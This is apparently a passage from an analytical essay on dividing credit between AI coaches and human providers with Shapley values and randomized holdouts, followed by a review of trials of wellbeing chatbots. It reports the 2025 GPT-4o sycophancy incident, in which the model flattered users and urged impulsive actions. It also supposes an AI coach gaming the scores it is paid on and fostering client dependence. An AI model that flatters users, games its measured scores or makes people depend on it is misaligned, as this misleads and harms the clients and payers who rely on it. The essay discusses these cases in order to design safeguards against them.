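*Incentives and Services for College Achievement* (Angrist, Lang and Oreopoulos, 2009) reports a trial of this kind with two forms of help, which requires four groups. One group of first-year students was offered academic support services, a second was offered money for good grades, a third was offered both, and the fourth was the control. The 2006 draft gives a sample of about 1,600 students at a large Canadian university. Service use was highest among women and in the combined group. The combination raised women's grades and academic standing, and the gains lasted through the end of second year.

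An earlier version, *Lead Them to Water and Pay Them to Drink* (2006), found no effect on men's grades from any of the programs. Women offered money had higher first-term grades, with or without the services, but these gains faded somewhat by the end of the year. The three economists concluded that the combination was more promising than either part alone. Without the combined group, they could easily have dismissed the services. If neither part has a lasting effect by itself, the Shapley value splits the joint gain equally between them. That split would apply only to women, because the men's grades show no gain to divide, and a contract that averaged the results for men and women would hide this difference.

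Online companies can run much larger trials. Buchholz, Bellini and colleagues (2022), in *Fair Effect Attribution in Parallel Online Experiments*, used Shapley values to divide the effect of three experiments that Amazon Music ran at the same time for two weeks in July 2021, with millions of observations. Each experiment showed new editorial content to a random subset of users. Together they lowered the click-through rate, the share of displayed items that people click on, by 1.27% compared with showing none of them. The team calculated each experiment's part in three ways:

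| Method | First experiment | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each experiment compared with its own control group | −1.33% | −0.87% | −1.28% |
| Equal division within each combination | −0.59% | −0.24% | −0.44% |
| Shapley value | −10.19% | +7.93% | +0.99% |

The last two rows each sum to −1.27%. No figure in the first two rows is statistically distinguishable from zero, while the Shapley values show a clear loss from the first experiment and a clear gain from the second. The team computed Shapley values within each combination of experiments that users actually saw, then weighted the results by how common each combination was. The first experiment did substantial harm in the small group of users who saw it alone. This harm did not show up in the ordinary comparison because about 66% of users saw all three experiments.

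Buchholz and colleagues suggest switching the first experiment off, but that doesn't follow from its Shapley value. They report that the harm disappeared when the other two experiments were also running, as they were for most users. To decide whether to switch the first experiment off for those users, Amazon would need to compare the result of all three experiments with the result of just the second and third. That difference is the first experiment's removal credit.

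The team left the problem of missing combinations for later work, but it is a serious problem for a funder paying the providers. Researchers who use Shapley values to explain a machine-learning model can rerun the model on any combination of inputs, whereas a funder can't replay a client's life with a different combination of services. Someone has to guess the outcomes for the missing combinations, and the providers have an interest in what that guess is.

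Suppose no client has ever had the coach alone. The coach's company persuades the funder that such clients would gain 10 points over no help, when they would actually gain 4. The coach's Shapley value rises by a third of the 6-point exaggeration, from 2.83 to 4.83, and the therapist and the adviser lose a point each. The funder has little reason to check the claim, because it still pays for 12 points in total.

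### Splitting, merging and choosing the players

A provider can also raise its share without lying about any outcome. Suppose the company behind the coach registers it as two services, A1 and A2, and the client uses both. Each does everything the coach did, so the client gains nothing from using the second. Averaged over the 24 possible orders of four players, the two services together get 3.17 points, up from 2.83 for the single coach. The therapist's share falls from 6.83 to 6.42, and the adviser's rises slightly.

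Adding copies of the coach raises their combined share because the coach contributes most when it comes before the therapist. A single coach comes before the therapist in half of the orders, while at least one of two copies does in two thirds of them. With ten copies the combined share is 3.74, and as more are added it approaches 4, the coach's effect when acting alone.

Copying would hurt the debt adviser, who adds nothing until the therapist joins. Two interchangeable advisers would get 1.5 points between them instead of 2.33. Splitting the job into two halves that are useless separately, such as one firm that opens the letters and another that negotiates with the lenders, would raise the combined share to 3.17.

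*Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) studies this second kind of split in markets for AI training data, where a seller can open several accounts. If two sellers are both indispensable, each gets half. If one of them divides its data between two accounts and the result needs both, there are now three indispensable players. Each gets a third, so that seller gets two thirds. With k accounts it gets k/(k + 1). The example proves the paper's general result that no payment rule can both give every registered player its exact Shapley value and make it pointless to register under several names.

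Splitting a contributor into parts can raise its total credit even when the parts are neither copies nor indispensable. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) call this a shell company attack in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, and show that it raises credit on average when returns diminish quickly at first and then level off. Suppose one, two, three and four coaching sessions bring total gains of 8, 12, 14 and 15 points, whoever gives them. If two companies give two sessions each, each is credited with 7.5 points. If one of them puts its two sessions under separate names, it gets 8 points in total and its rival gets 7.

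Merging can also increase providers' combined credit, though Sempere describes the incentive as one to split. Suppose any two of three providers are enough to raise the score by 12 points, and one alone achieves nothing. Each gets credit for 4 points. If two of them merge, the new firm can produce the full gain alone, so the third provider becomes a null player and the firm gets credit for all 12.

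All of these moves exploit the fact that the axioms take the list of players as given, but people can also disagree about the list in good faith. The client, for example, has a good claim to be on it, because the providers could have achieved nothing if the client had refused to take part. Adding the client as an indispensable fourth player gives the client 5.58 points and cuts the coach's share from 2.83 to 1.25, the therapist's to 3.58 and the adviser's to 1.58.

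Sempere's *Shapley values* gives an invented example from public health. A state government vaccinates 3 million people, and a charity's reminders bring in another 500,000. If the government counts as one player, the charity gets credit for 250,000 vaccinations. If the government counts as ten agencies, all of them necessary, the charity gets credit for about 45,000, and its cost per vaccination rises from $0.40 to $2.20.

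*Shapley Values II* asks why Newton should count as a player and the apple should not. A person's parents and grandparents were also necessary for whatever that person achieved. There is probably no general answer to this question. A contract can list the parties it might pay and treat everyone else as background, but then the listed parties get the credit for whatever an unlisted person, such as the client's sister, made possible.

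### Defenses and what they cost

The obvious defense is to group players by owner. If A1 and A2 belong to one company, the funder counts them as one player, and the share goes back to 2.83. This works as long as the funder can find out who owns each product. A software company can create an extra player more easily than a therapist can, because it can set up a new brand in an afternoon, while a second therapist's license is hard to get.

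Burnat and Davidson try to do without ownership records by clustering similar items of data and paying each cluster as a single player. In tests on synthetic data, sellers who submitted copies or near-copies under several names earned 1.74 times their honest pay under the ordinary Shapley value, and 0.96 times with clustering. Experiments with images and news articles showed that the right similarity cutoff depends on the kind of data.

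If the cutoff is too loose, clustering merges honest competitors. That could happen often with AI coaches, since independent companies build on the same few language models and their advice may be nearly identical. If A1 and A2 really were rivals, clustering would wrongly cut their combined share from 3.17 to 2.83. Similarity also doesn't help against the adviser's trick, because opening letters doesn't resemble negotiating with lenders. Burnat and Davidson acknowledge that such splits require other evidence, such as linked accounts or identity checks.

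Charging a fee for each registration also discourages splitting, since each extra name brings in less than the one before. But the fee has to grow with the number of clients. At $100 a point, a second name earns the coach only $33 per client, but about $333,000 over 10,000 clients.

Lee and colleagues compute a Shapley value for each individual item of data and credit a group with the sum of its members' values, so regrouping the same items changes nothing. They prove that this is the only method that satisfies their versions of the Shapley axioms and also keeps a group's value the same however the others divide themselves up. But the method needs a fixed list of smallest units, and help for a person has no natural unit. If the unit were a message, a chatbot could produce more of them at almost no cost. Sempere speculatively suggests counting moments of consciousness, which would make an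 AI coach's credit depend on whether it is conscious.

Another option is the Banzhaf value, which gives equal weight to every combination of the other providers instead of every order of joining. In the worked case, the coach gets 2.75 points, the therapist 6.75 and the adviser 2.25. If the coach registers as two interchangeable services, they still get 2.75 between them, and three would get only 2.06 in total. The adviser also gains nothing by splitting the job in half.

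The three values sum to 11.75 instead of 12, so they no longer satisfy efficiency. A funder might not mind a gap of a quarter of a point, but the gap can be much larger. Three honest, interchangeable providers who together raise a score by 10 points would get 2.5 each, leaving a quarter of the improvement uncredited. Burnat and Davidson warn that scaling the values up to the full total can again reward a provider for using more than one name. This happens in the worked case, where the coach would get 2.81 points under one name and 2.93 under two.

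## Randomized holdouts: how they work and how they are gamed

Every rule for dividing credit needs estimates of what the providers caused, and a randomized holdout is the most reliable way to get one for a single provider. The payer gives a service to most people and withholds it from a randomly chosen group, whose outcomes are used to estimate what would have happened to everyone else without it. Software companies routinely run such comparisons, which they call A/B tests. US utilities use them to evaluate letters that compare a household's energy use with that of similar homes. According to a paper published by ACEEE, an American energy-efficiency group, the letters typically save only 1–2% of a household's annual consumption. This is small compared with the normal variation in energy use, so randomized trials became the standard way to measure it. An AI coach that adds 2 points to a fluctuating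 score presents much the same measurement problem.

### From eligibility to analysis

Suppose a health service wants to know how much the coach helps its clients. It first writes down who is eligible, for example adults who have asked for help and scored below 45 on the well-being questionnaire. Because the same rule applies to clients who get the coach and clients who are held out, regression to the mean should raise both groups' scores equally.

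The service then asks for consent and collects a starting score before anyone knows who will get the coach. If it asked afterwards, people who had not been given the coach would probably refuse more often, and the groups would no longer be alike. A computer then assigns each client at random. The coach's company should not be able to see or influence the assignment process, because it could steer promising clients toward its own product.

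Six months later, the service gives the questionnaire to everyone it assigned, including clients who never opened the app or deleted it in the first week. It compares the average for everyone assigned the coach with the average for everyone held out. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) explains that this method, called intention-to-treat analysis, keeps the randomization valid.

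Comparing users with non-users would be a mistake, because people choose whether to use the system. In a trial covering over 10,000 visits to a Chinese hospital, Chen, Li and colleagues (*Directional AI Advice*, 2026) randomly offered some patients a chatbot before their appointments. Only 17% of those offered the chatbot used it, and take-up was higher among patients who were younger, male, employed or visiting for the first time.

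Analysts can still estimate the effect on users by dividing the effect of the offer by the share of people who took it up. Being offered the chatbot lowered patients' chance of getting a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, so the estimated reduction for those who used it is about 27 points. This method assumes that the offer has no effect on people who ignore it. A contract can base payment on either number, but it must multiply the first by the number of people offered the service and the second by the number who used it.

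### Why the other providers cancel out

Clients in both groups may also get help from therapists, debt advisers or sisters. Random assignment doesn't depend on any of this, so on average both groups have the same share of people with a good therapist, a new job or a bad flu. These influences shift both groups' average outcomes equally and cancel out when we subtract one from the other. In any single trial, the match is only approximate. If half of all clients have a therapist, the shares in two groups of 100 will typically differ by about 7 percentage points. With 1,570 in each group, the typical difference is about 2 points.

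Let S stand for the other helpers a client has. The difference between the groups then estimates

average of [Y(S with A) − Y(S)]

over all the clients in the trial. The bracket is the coach's removal credit for one client. Suppose half of the clients have both the therapist and the adviser, a quarter have only the therapist, and a quarter have nobody. In the worked case, the coach adds 2, 1 and 4 points for these groups, so the trial would find

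(1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × 1) + (1/4 × 4) = 2.25

A payer can't assume this result will hold where people have different help. The coach may also change what other help its clients get. If it persuades them to see a therapist, the difference between the groups includes whatever those extra sessions achieve. That difference is the right figure for deciding whether to keep the coach, though the therapist may deserve some of the credit.

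The cancellation fails if what happens in one group affects the other. For instance, coached clients might need fewer therapy sessions, and the free slots might go to clients in the holdout, which would make the coach look less useful than it is. Chen and colleagues checked for this by randomly choosing which physicians would see any patients with chatbot access, and then which of those physicians' patients would get it. Patients without access fared the same whether or not their physician saw other patients who had it, so there was no sign of spillover, at least when only 17% of the patients offered the chatbot used it.

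### Withholding, withdrawing, delaying and encouraging

A payer can create the comparison group in four ways, and they measure different things:

| Design | Comparison group | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding | New clients who never get the coach | The effect of having had it |
| Withdrawing | Existing users who lose it | The effect of losing it now |
| Delaying | New clients who get it later | The effect of having it during the wait |
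| Encouraging | People who may use it but receive no invitation | The effect on people whom an invitation persuades |

Withholding AI from people who have never used it best fits the question of how much credit AI deserves for past improvements, but such people are getting harder to find. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) so withdrew AI from 625 active ChatGPT users instead. Half gave up AI assistants for 14 days and the rest for only one day, while a browser extension blocked 36 AI services. The two-week group became slightly less lonely than the one-day group.

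That trial also shows how hard it is to withdraw AI cleanly. It recruited only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded some of those who rely on it most. The long abstainers could earn a bonus of $80 and the others $5.71, so the groups differed in more than their use of AI. By the final survey, 14% of the long abstainers and 26% of the others had dropped out.

METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, had worse trouble when it tried to repeat a trial of AI coding tools (METR, 2026). The trial randomly assigned each programming task to be done with or without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. Others declined to take part. METR concluded that its estimate of the speedup was probably too low.

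Delaying access is easier to accept because everyone gets the service in the end, but the comparison lasts only until the delayed group gets it. Encouraging people to use the service takes nothing away from anyone, and its main drawback is that it requires a large number of people.

### How many people it takes

Suppose the true effect is d standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary from person to person. To have an 80% chance of detecting it with the usual 5% test, a trial with two equal groups needs

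n per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

If only a share p of the people are held out, the total becomes 7.85 / (d² × p × (1 − p)).

| Effect (standard deviations) | People per group, equal split | Total if a tenth are held out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 175 | 970 |
| 0.2 | 390 | 2,180 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 8,700 |
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 34,900 |

On a questionnaire with a standard deviation of 10 points, the coach's 2 points are an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. A trial with 100 people in each group would detect it less than a third of the time. Detecting an effect of 0.1 while holding out a tenth of users takes about 8,700 people, almost three times as many as an equal split, but only about 870 of them go without the service instead of 1,570. A large AI company could find that many users in minutes, whereas a clinic might need years.

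Real trials need more people than this, partly because some participants will drop out. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), a survey of people who use the chatbot service Character.AI, reached only 37% of its participants again after about a year. At that rate, a trial would have to start with about 4,200 people per group to finish with 1,570. Low take-up increases the required number even more. If only 17% of people accept an invitation, an effect of 0.1 on users shrinks to 0.017 across the group, and detecting it takes about 54,000 people per group.

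Adjusting for starting scores reduces the number of participants a trial needs, by a quarter if starting and final scores have a correlation of 0.5. Surveying people repeatedly also reduces it. Zhao and colleagues planned their sample to detect an effect of at least 0.3, but they found an effect of 0.10 on loneliness, which their trial could easily have missed.

Paying the company according to the measured effect requires still more precision. With 1,570 people per group and a true effect of 1 point, the estimate will usually fall between 0.3 and 1.7. At $100 a point, the company could earn anywhere from $30 to $170 per client for the same work. Getting the estimate to usually fall within 0.1 points of the true effect would take about 77,000 people per group, so a contract with a smaller trial should probably pool results over several years or limit how much the payment can vary.

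### When the control group uses another AI

A holdout from one chatbot measures its advantage over the next best option, because a client without access to it can open another in about a minute. In *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026), 29% of the 354 people who used AI for emotional support used more than one platform.

Suppose a rival would also add 2 points, and three quarters of the control group use it. The coach's measured effect then falls from 2 points to half a point, and detecting it takes 16 times as many people. If every AI company ran its own holdout, each might measure almost no effect, as with the interchangeable providers whose removal credits are all zero.

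In *Substitution and Dropout Bias in Social Experiments*, Heckman, Hohmann and colleagues (2000) studied a trial of classroom training in which many people in the control group found similar training elsewhere. They warned that if a program fails to beat its close substitutes, that doesn't show that training is ineffective.

Head Start, the US preschool program for poor children, is a clearer example. A lottery in 2002 gave some of its applicants a place and refused others. Being offered a place raised test scores by only about 0.1 standard deviations, and the gains soon faded, so many people concluded that the program was ineffective. But Kline and Walters (2015) point out in *Evaluating Public Programs with Close Substitutes* that about a third of the control group had gone to other preschools. They estimate that Head Start had a large short-run effect on children who would otherwise have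 stayed at home and a small one on children who would have gone to another preschool.

They argue that the next best option is still the right baseline for deciding whether to expand Head Start, as long as the other preschools have room. Families will still have those alternatives, so measuring the effect as if they didn't would mislead the government. The cost calculation should account for the alternatives too, because a child who moves to Head Start from another subsidized preschool saves the government money there. By their estimate, Head Start roughly breaks even if these savings are ignored and returns nearly twice its cost if they are counted.

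The same reasoning applies to a health service deciding whether to buy a particular AI coach. If clients would get the same help from a free chatbot, the service shouldn't pay much for the coach. But a government deciding whether to restrict AI coaching, or a researcher asking whether it helps people at all, needs a control group that uses no AI. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) came close to this with students, whose control group used almost no AI. Permission to use AI raised use by 66 percentage points. If a ban on AI isn't enforced, some people in the control group will use it anyway. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) estimates that 13% of its control group secretly used AI, based partly on sudden jumps in the length of their answers.

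The contract should name the baseline, since the choice can change the result by a point and a half per client. The evaluator should also ask both groups what else they use. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalized chatbots, reran its analyses using each participant's earliest answer about outside AI use, and none of the main findings changed. An early answer is safer because being held out may push people toward other chatbots, and adjusting for that would distort the comparison.

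### The objection to withholding help

One objection to holdouts is that they deny help to people who need it so that someone can calculate a payment. *Placebo Effects in Psychotherapy* describes a strict reading of the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's principles for research on people. On that reading, an untreated group is acceptable only if the illness is minor and no effective therapy exists.

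The most common defense of randomly withholding a service is that there isn't enough of it for everyone, so a lottery is the fairest way to share it. *Measuring Success*, a guide from Social Finance, a US nonprofit that designs pay-for-success contracts, recommends randomized trials mainly for programs with more applicants than places. This defense works well for therapists but not for software, which can usually serve another client at very little cost.

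In the case of AI, a better reply is that nobody knows yet whether the service helps. The trial by Zhao and colleagues showed that taking a popular tool away can leave people slightly better off in some respects. But once a good trial has found a benefit, continuing the holdout just to set the price is much harder to defend.

Payers can also reduce what the control group loses by letting its members keep their usual care, giving them the coach after a few months, or limiting the group to a tenth of the clients. Consent helps too, although a desperate person may agree to anything that offers a chance of help. Sometimes payers should not randomize at all. In a Massachusetts project that Social Finance describes, the partners declined to randomize newly arrived refugees who urgently needed jobs, but they did randomize about 2,000 people in an English program because there was less evidence of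 its effect on earnings.

### Weakening the control group

A company paid according to the gap in outcomes between its users and a holdout group can widen that gap by making the holdout group do worse. It might insist that people in the holdout group get no other support, or give them a clumsy free version of the app that discourages them from looking for anything better.

Therapy research suggests how large a difference this could make. Cuijpers, Miguel and colleagues (2024), in *The overestimation of the effect sizes of psychotherapies for depression*, compared 333 randomized trials. Therapy had an average effect of 0.95 standard deviations against a waiting list and 0.63 against usual care. The therapy groups improved about equally in both kinds of trial, but people on waiting lists improved less than people in usual care. On a questionnaire with a standard deviation of 10, the gap between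 the two effects is 3.2 points, more than the coach's whole effect.

Part of the gap may exist because usual care helps, but waiting could also hold people back if they put off making changes until their treatment starts. Either way, a waiting list is the wrong counterfactual for a client who would otherwise have had ordinary care. Researchers often choose one for innocent reasons, and *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a trial of a well-being app, lists its waiting-list control as a limitation. *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found no clear difference between active and passive control groups among 14 chatbot trials, though so few trials could easily miss one.

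The defense is to specify the control group's care in the contract, have someone other than the company deliver it, and record what people actually receive.

### Making the client depend on the coach

Like the therapist in the earlier example, the coach can raise its removal credit by making itself harder to do without. Suppose the client comes to rely on it to book therapy, keep the therapist's exercises and receive the debt adviser's letters. All three providers together still add 12 points, but if the coach is removed, the adviser can't reach the client, so the therapist and the adviser together add 6 points instead of 10.

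| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All three providers | 12 | 12 |
| Therapist and adviser without the coach | 10 | 6 |
| Coach's removal credit | 2 | 6 |
| Coach's Shapley value | 2.83 | 4.17 |

The client is no better off, and would now be in trouble if the company went bankrupt. The Shapley value limits the damage because it counts the sabotaged combination in only a third of the orders. But the coach's extra 1.33 points come out of the other two providers' shares.

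Clients can also come to depend on an AI without anyone planning it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which some participants solved fraction problems with an AI assistant and then lost it without warning. In the second experiment, they then solved 71% of the test problems, while people who had never had the assistant solved 77%. A withdrawal trial would use the 71% as its counterfactual and so credit the AI with 6 percentage points more than a withholding trial would, even though those 6 points measure harm that the AI did.

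This was after a session of about 15 minutes, and evidence from longer use is mixed. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a Polish study of doctors who used AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% before they started using it routinely to 22.4% afterwards. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, found no significant loss among 13 Norwegian doctors after the AI was removed. Both studies are before-and-after comparisons, so the evidence is inconclusive.

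Randomizing new clients is a good defense if the dependence develops only in people who use the coach. The holdout then still gets 10 points from the therapist and the adviser. The defense fails if the clinic closes its phone line because most clients now book through the app, since this hurts the holdout as well. The contract should therefore guarantee that people can reach every other provider without going through the coach. The payer should also track the control group's results over the years. If the measured effect grows because people without the coach are doing worse, the growth doesn't justify a higher fee. Holding back part of the fee until some months after the coach has left would reward the company for improvements that last.

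### Choosing whom and when to test

A valid trial can mislead, even without cheating, if the company chooses where to run it. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) examined 111 randomized trials of the home energy letters sent by the company Opower, covering 8.6 million households. The first ten trials substantially overstated how well the program would work at the next 101 sites. Utilities in more environmentalist areas were more likely to adopt the program, and their customers responded more. Utilities also tended to start with their heaviest users, who had more to save.

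An AI company could test its coach on motivated young clients and then use the result to bill for all its clients. It could also check the results repeatedly and stop the trial when they look favorable. If the coach has no effect and the company checks at five evenly spaced points, planning to stop as soon as a standard test shows a significant difference, its chance of finding one by luck rises from 5% to about 14%.

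The best protection is to keep a small random holdout at every site throughout the contract, so that the trial covers the same people the payer is paying for. The parties should also publish the eligibility rule, the outcome and the end date before the first client enrolls.

### Losing track of failures

Suppose the coach has no effect. In each group of 100 clients, half gain 20 points and half gain 8, for an average of 14. Then 20 of the coached clients who gained 8 points cancel their subscriptions, and the company surveys only current subscribers. The other 80 average a gain of 15.5, so the coach seems to have added 1.5 points.

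*Flawed Social Experiments* (2013) counts the bias caused by participants dropping out among the most important flaws in real trials. In chatbot research, Zhang and colleagues found two trials in which the groups' dropout rates differed by 34 and 24 percentage points, above the usual limit of 15. They judged none of the 14 trials they assessed to be at low risk of bias overall.

Even careful researchers can bias a comparison by excluding people after the treatment has begun. In their first experiment, Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems. The AI assistant helped its users solve these problems, so the rule and an attention check removed 3% of the AI group and 26% of the control group. The control group had probably lost its weakest members, and it beat the AI group by 17 percentage points on the test. In the second experiment, the researchers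 screened people before anyone had help, and the gap was 6 points.

An independent evaluator should follow up with everyone assigned to either group, using contact details that don't depend on the app. The contract can require that anyone who still can't be found be counted in the way that is worst for the company, such as no gain for a missing coached client and a large gain for a missing control client. In the example, counting the 20 missing clients as having gained nothing would cut the coached average to 12.4, so the company would have a strong reason to help find them.

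### Optimizing the measured score

Even a perfect comparison can measure the wrong thing. An A/B test of a chatbot update is a randomized holdout in which the control group keeps the old version. In April 2025, OpenAI ran one on an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. Users who tried the new version seemed to like it, and automated evaluations also looked good. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway.

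The new version was sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that it flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals it trained the model on, and thought this had probably made the model more agreeable. Its A/B tests measured the same kind of ratings, along with users' preferences and usage patterns, so a model that had learned to please people was likely to pass. OpenAI first blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, in a statement quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025).

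OpenAI was not paid for each thumbs-up. A company paid for each point on the questionnaire would have more reason to train its coach on the scores, and the coach could raise them without improving anyone's life, by rehearsing the questions with clients or sending them the form on a good day. For example, the client from the first section has a monthly score of 40, 50 or 60 with equal odds. If the coach can submit the better of two months' scores, the submitted score will average 54.4 instead of 50.

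OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let doubts about a model's behavior block a launch even when the A/B tests look good. A payer can go further by having the evaluator set the survey date and send the form to both groups outside the app. The evaluator can also keep some questions secret from the company, check the answers against records such as unpaid bills or missed appointments, and survey everyone again six months after the coaching ends.

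## What randomized trials of AI systems have found

Researchers have run a fair number of trials that give an AI system to some people and not to others, and measure outcomes such as mood, loneliness or exam results. People given the AI system often do somewhat better than people given nothing. When the control group gets something else to do, the advantage tends to shrink or disappear. How much improvement we can credit to an AI system therefore depends heavily on what the control group does, and without a control group we can credit it with very little.

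### Four weeks with Ash and no control group

Ash is a chatbot for mental health support. Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues (2026), in *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI*, followed 1,284 people who started using it in the first half of 2026. The app asked them a few questions around the time of their first session and again four weeks later. Every measure of daily life improved:

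| Measure | Start | Week 4 | Dip that would explain the whole gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction (0–10) | 4.96 | 5.46 | 1.1 |
| Satisfaction with relationships (1–9) | 4.50 | 5.03 | 1.4 |
| Sleep quality (0–10) | 4.38 | 5.02 | 1.3 |
| Days out of the house in the past week | 4.83 | 5.10 | 0.7 |

The sample is large enough to rule out chance. Life satisfaction, for example, rose by 0.50 points, give or take 0.14. But because the baseline is each person's own past, the gain includes the effects of everything else that happened in those four weeks. It also includes regression to the mean, since people probably tend to download a mental health app in a bad week.

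The last column shows how bad that week would have to be, estimated with the earlier formula for the expected rise without help, (1 − r) × d. For life satisfaction, the correlation r between the two scores was about 0.53, so an average dip d of 1.1 points would produce the whole gain even if Ash had no effect. (Part of that correlation probably reflects lasting differences between people, so a smaller dip might be enough.) Users started 1.7 points below the international average that Van Swearingen and colleagues cite, so an average dip of about a point is easy to believe, even though some users had presumably been unhappy for years and weren't in a dip.

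The study includes only people who answered the second survey, so those who tried Ash and gave up are missing. Those who remained opened the app on about 18 of the 28 days and were more active than typical users. But the first survey opened only at the end of the first session, so the starting score already includes any relief from that session, which biases the result against Ash.

Users who opened Ash on more days finished with higher scores, even after adjusting for their starting scores. Ash may have caused the difference, or people whose lives were going better may have found it easier to keep up a daily habit. Active days explained only about 1% of the remaining variation in final scores.

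Van Swearingen and colleagues, two of whom work for the company behind Ash, acknowledge that the changes may reflect regression to the mean or natural recovery. Their data show that people who kept using Ash for a month were not, on average, getting worse, but can't show how much Ash helped or harmed them. For example, one question asked users whether they had special abilities that others lack, to detect an inflated self-image. Scores on it didn't change, but nobody knows whether they would have fallen without Ash.

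### Compared with nothing

A breakup is a good test of how much people recover without help. Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné (2026), in *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?*, recruited 254 American and British adults who had been through one. They randomly gave about half of them a single session, typically 20 minutes, with a chatbot that challenges painful beliefs about the breakup. The others only filled in surveys. Among the people who answered the later surveys, distress on a 16-question scale fell as follows:

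| | After 7 days | After about a month |
|---|---|---|
| Fall with the chatbot | 9.23 | 9.84 |
| Fall without it | 3.68 | 7.26 |
| Difference | 5.55 | 2.58 |
| Difference as a share of the chatbot group's improvement | 60% | 26% |

The chatbot group's scores barely changed after the first week, but the control group kept recovering, which halved the improvement that could be credited to the chatbot. A before-and-after chart of the chatbot group alone would still show a large, lasting improvement. The session may mostly have sped up a recovery that would have happened anyway. Earlier relief is still worth something to a person in distress, but a payer who measured the effect at day 7 would pay about twice as much as one who waited a month.

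Both estimates are rough. The main statistical model estimates the effect at 5.4 points after a week (95% confidence interval 3.0 to 7.7) and 2.9 points after a month (0.5 to 5.3). By day 7, 35% of the chatbot group and 31% of the control group had dropped out. The researchers offered the one-month survey only to people who had completed the first day's surveys, which excluded some participants after random assignment. The chatbot group also saw a "breakup recovery score" before the conversation, so the effect can't be credited to the conversation alone.

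The people who got no help improved by about 0.3 standard deviations in a week, more than Ash's users gained on any measure in four weeks. This shows that gains of that size can happen without help. It doesn't prove that Ash had no effect, because the two groups had different problems.

*AI for Proactive Mental Health* tested Flourish, a well-being app with an AI coach, in a trial of 486 students at three US colleges. Some students got the app, while the rest spent six weeks on a waiting list with whatever support their college already offered. At the end, the app group reported more positive feelings than the waiting-list group, by 0.33 standard deviations (roughly 0.12 to 0.54). Loneliness, belonging and resilience also improved slightly more in the app group. There was no detectable effect on depression, anxiety or stress.

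Most of the smaller results have p-values between 0.02 and 0.05, which is not very strong evidence in a trial with so many outcomes. Three of the six researchers have ties to the company that makes the app. Judging by the reported statistics, about 350 students were still answering at week 6, a dropout rate of around 28%.

Comparing app users only with their own past would have been wrong in both directions. Loneliness fell in both groups as the semester went on, so this comparison would have overstated the app's effect. Flourishing, a broad measure of well-being, stayed level among app users and slipped a little in the control group, so the same comparison would have missed the benefit.

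### Compared with another activity

Students who got the app also set aside time for their well-being every week and probably expected to feel better. Giving the control group a different activity helps avoid crediting the AI with the effects of time and expectation. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, paid 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either talking to the companion chatbot Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or how they thought the activity had affected their relationships.

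About 15% of participants dropped out, and the analysis covers the 155 who finished. A trial of that size has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.45 standard deviations, but only about a 50% chance of detecting one as large as Flourish's. The result is therefore consistent with Replika being useless, but also with a modest benefit, a modest harm, or a benefit that people can get equally well from Wordle.

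The trial is also a reason to be careful with users' own accounts of what has helped them, which the Meaning Alignment Institute's plan relies on. People who saw the chatbot as more humanlike were much more likely to believe it had helped their relationships (the correlation reached 0.71 by the last day), but they did not score significantly higher on a separate questionnaire about their social lives.

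An AI system sometimes keeps its advantage when compared with an active control group. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) compared talking to a chatbot with journaling about the same topics, and found that people felt happier after talking to the chatbot. But it measured happiness in the moment, which is not enough to show that someone's life improved.

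### Compared with another chatbot

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran a much larger trial, reported in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025). A representative UK sample of 2,302 people each had one 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while the control group talked to the same model about hobbies. About 95% of participants answered a second survey two to three weeks later, an unusually high response rate.

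By then, 75% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the AI's advice. Immediately after the conversation, the whole group had felt slightly worse than the hobby group, scoring 0.09 points lower on a combined well-being measure (interval 0.03 to 0.15 lower), where one point is roughly a standard deviation. At the second survey, they scored 0.02 points lower (interval 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher).

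That interval is narrow enough to rule out all but a tiny average benefit of the advice over a chat about hobbies. The paper's full title makes a stronger claim, that the advice "does not improve their well-being", which the design can't support because everyone in the trial talked to GPT-4o. If a friendly conversation about hobbies does people good, the advice may have done them just as much good. Finding out would require a comparison group that didn't use any AI.

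Among people who got personal advice, those who followed it gained 0.11 more in well-being than those who didn't. In the control group, people who followed tips about their hobbies gained 0.17 more than those who ignored them, so the likelier explanation for both differences is that people who are ready to change something both follow advice and feel better. Without the control group, the first difference would look like proof that the personal advice worked. About 6–8% of participants had clinically worse symptoms at the second survey, but it would be unfair to blame the AI for this, because the rate was much the same whether they had talked about their problems or their hobbies.

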